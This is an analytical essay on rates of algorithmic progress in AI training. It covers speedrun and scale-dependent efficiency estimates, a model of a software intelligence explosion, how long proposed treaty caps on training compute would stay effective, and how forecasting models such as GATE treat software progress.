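The post also examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible. Efficiency in FLOP has risen by about 1.61x a year since 2019. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a joint gain of 1.57x a year (interval 1.49 to 1.65) in the experiment with seven years of public recipes and text collections.

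The close agreement is partly luck, because the three rates measure different things. The 1.58x includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers but not better data. The speedrun starts after that switch and holds the data fixed. The 1.57x includes better data and is based on test scores instead of loss. For 2019 to 2023, the fitted experiments imply a total gain of 2.85x, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77x. Still, all three small-scale rates are well below 3x.

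But past shares may be a poor guide to future methods. Two changes supplied most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed, and two cases are too few to show that the next large advance will also need more compute. Their study also ends in 2023 and measures only pretraining loss. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, was equivalent to using about ten times the pretraining compute, though it also increased the compute used per answer.

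Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes a year in which models improved without much growth in training compute, and gives better data as the more likely explanation. McCandlish's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train also suggests that progress can continue without increasingly large training runs.

Reinforcement learning may depend on scale, as Tillman expects, because a model has to succeed occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. A model that solves a problem in 0.1 percent of attempts has a 6 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, while a model that solves it in 5 percent of attempts has a 96 percent chance. But nobody has published a gain function for this kind of training, so the case for a slowdown is much stronger for pretraining loss than for ability in general.

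### A software intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect that once AI systems can do AI research, they will improve their own software faster and faster, even on a fixed stock of chips. The usual model of this software intelligence explosion relates software efficiency S to cumulative research effort R:

S ∝ R^r

Doubling R, all the research done so far, doubles efficiency S if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that doubling S lets the same chips do research twice as fast. R then grows at a rate proportional to R^r, and each doubling of R takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. Published estimates of r include values above and below 1.

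Scale dependence could lower r. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast at constant training compute, which would halve r and could plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. If r fell from 1.5 to 0.75, each doubling of research would take 1.19 times as long as the last, instead of 0.71 times.

A different correction raises r. Many estimates use software progress of 3x a year, but Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of about 10x once post-training is included, with an 80 percent range of 2x to 50x. Because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly rate, this change roughly doubles r and would cancel the halving. Neither correction is well measured. The essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but that the need for training compute doesn't rule it out.

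Tillman argues that slower past progress at fixed compute is a reason to expect slower progress in an explosion, but that past progress is weaker evidence if new methods become useful only at high compute. If an explosion began when training runs had reached 10³² FLOP, researchers might find many methods that were useless at 10²⁷. Tillman compares this to organising people, since doing it well probably brings greater gains with 10,000 people than with ten.

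The second argument mainly widens the uncertainty, because nobody has sampled the methods that work only at high compute, and they could be plentiful or scarce. It should make people less confident in their forecasts, whether they thought an explosion very unlikely or nearly certain.

Automated researchers might also make fast progress without larger training runs. Patel and Han quote Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that many past improvements in training data look like changes that AI systems could find by trial and error. One percent of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would be enough for 100,000 tests of 10¹⁹ FLOP each. At that scale, data brought larger gains than recipes in Patel and Han's experiment.

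Tests that use little compute would help most with changes whose benefits carry over to large models, such as recipe changes that give the same gain at every scale. Data filters are less certain, because their gains can fade as models grow. Most of the text collections in the experiment were also selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much researchers can improve training data by selecting from a fixed archive. Automated researchers would eventually have to create better data themselves, for example by building new tasks for reinforcement learning.

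### How long a cap on training runs would last

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, an open model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover new models that use as much compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists other proposals that set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

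Scher and colleagues use Ho and colleagues' estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a fixed cap on training compute would allow more capable models every year, and eventually even consumer computers could become dangerous. This is one of their reasons for restricting AI research as well as training.

Suppose the treaty is meant to prevent any model as capable as one that today's methods could produce with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls by a factor g each year, a run at the limit reaches that ability after

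t = ln(10²⁶ / limit) / ln g

years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 2x | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13 years |
| 1.57x | 5.1 years | 10 years | 20 years |

At the small-scale rate, the 10²⁴ cap would last more than twice as long as at 3x. But that rate comes from runs of at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the cap. New methods whose gains grow with scale would weaken the cap faster. The 3x figure is also very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months for the time it takes the required compute to halve, so the 10²⁴ cap could last from 1.1 to 12 years.

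Tillman concludes that a hard cap would work better than its supporters assume, which weakens the case for restricting research. But this addresses only one of Scher and colleagues' reasons for restricting it. They also worry about sudden advances within deep learning and about other approaches that might need far less compute.

Scale dependence can make sudden advances larger, a risk that an average yearly rate of progress doesn't show. If the world knew only LSTMs, it might adopt the 10²⁴ cap to prevent what an LSTM could do with 10²⁶ FLOP. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a transformer would match that LSTM with about 2 × 10²² FLOP, far below the cap. This estimate extrapolates the LSTM curve by nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure means little, but a multiplier of 100 would be enough for a transformer to match the LSTM within the cap.

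Estimates that include post-training also imply that a cap would remain effective for less time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match earlier models fell by 16x to 60x a year. At those rates, the 10²⁴ cap would last between 13 and 20 months. Some of that progress probably came from training on the outputs of stronger models, which would become harder under a cap because nobody could train stronger models to produce those outputs.

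Developers could also make up for a smaller training run by letting the model think for longer. In the data collected for *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70 percent on a test of difficult science questions, while models trained with ten times the compute needed about 111,000. The benefit of longer thinking levelled off in every period, so it can replace only a limited amount of training. If longer thinking made up for a tenfold reduction in training compute, the 10²⁴ cap would last as long as the table gives for 10²⁵.

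The opposite policy would let training compute grow but restrict research. *AI 2040*, a proposal that Tillman discusses, would increase the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Tillman doubts this would work, because a method whose gain grows with compute becomes easier to notice as runs get larger. Even a badly built transformer would now clearly beat an LSTM. If an undiscovered method's multiplier grew by 1.9x with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did, the multiplier would grow 47-fold between 10²⁶ and 10³² FLOP. At the slower rate of a typical MoE design, it would grow only about fourfold. Someone would still have to try the method, so research restrictions could cause some delay.

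### Who gains from a published idea

An idea whose gain grows with compute is worth more to a developer with a larger budget, even if the idea is published. For example, the multiplier of Ant Group's recommended MoE design more than doubles between 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms may have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10¹⁶ FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at the 2023 frontier. A 20-fold gain is less than the 32-fold improvement in chips that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

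Some methods do not favour large developers. Distillation and strict data filters help small models most, and the gains from the NanoGPT speedrun were slightly larger in smaller models.

Large developers may have a second advantage if they alone can see that an idea works. Josephson argues that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer developers can afford frontier runs. Josephson replies that leading laboratories' "small" experiments are now larger than anything an independent researcher can run.

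Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute reported in the papers that introduced them. About half would have been possible with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no training compute because they only made existing calculations more efficient, though some of these required many chips. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

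The transformer is the most informative case because it has the largest scale-dependent gain in the reconstruction. All the experiments in the 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight P100 chips. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat them in a little over a day. Developers could see that the transformer was promising with far less compute than they needed to get its full benefit.

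Barnett's figures understate the compute needed for discovery, since they leave out failed experiments and most later tests at large scale. His count also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer. And it can't include ideas that researchers dropped because they looked bad in small models, which only a large laboratory would find.

Discovering better algorithms is also taking more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of training compute, the amount rose by about 2.5x a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. But frontier training runs grew faster, at about 4.2x a year, so the experiments behind a typical innovation shrank relative to a frontier run.

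Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is partly compatible with the claim by Gundlach and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction. A cap could leave researchers enough compute to discover new methods while preventing developers from using them at the scales where they save the most compute.

### How forecasting models treat software progress

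Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, represents all software progress with one number. S(t) is how many operations with older software one operation is worth at time t, and it grows with spending on software research, I:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

Here θ sets how productive research is, φ sets how much harder or easier improvements become as software gets better, and λ sets how strongly progress responds to spending. The same S applies to every training run. If training compute stopped growing but research spending continued, S would keep rising just as fast. The paper acknowledges that the model leaves out differences between compute scales.

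A simple correction would multiply S by a power of training compute, C. Suppose that S appears to grow 3x a year while compute grows 4.2x, and that half of the growth in S, counted in doublings, comes from the increase in compute. New ideas then raise efficiency by only 1.7x a year. The extra factor is (C/C₀)^0.38, where C₀ is the compute at the start. After five years without growth in training compute, the corrected model would predict a 16-fold gain from software, instead of the original model's 243-fold gain. The correction would also make S 34 times smaller for a developer with a ten-thousandth of the frontier's compute than for a developer at the frontier, whereas *GATE* gives both the same S.
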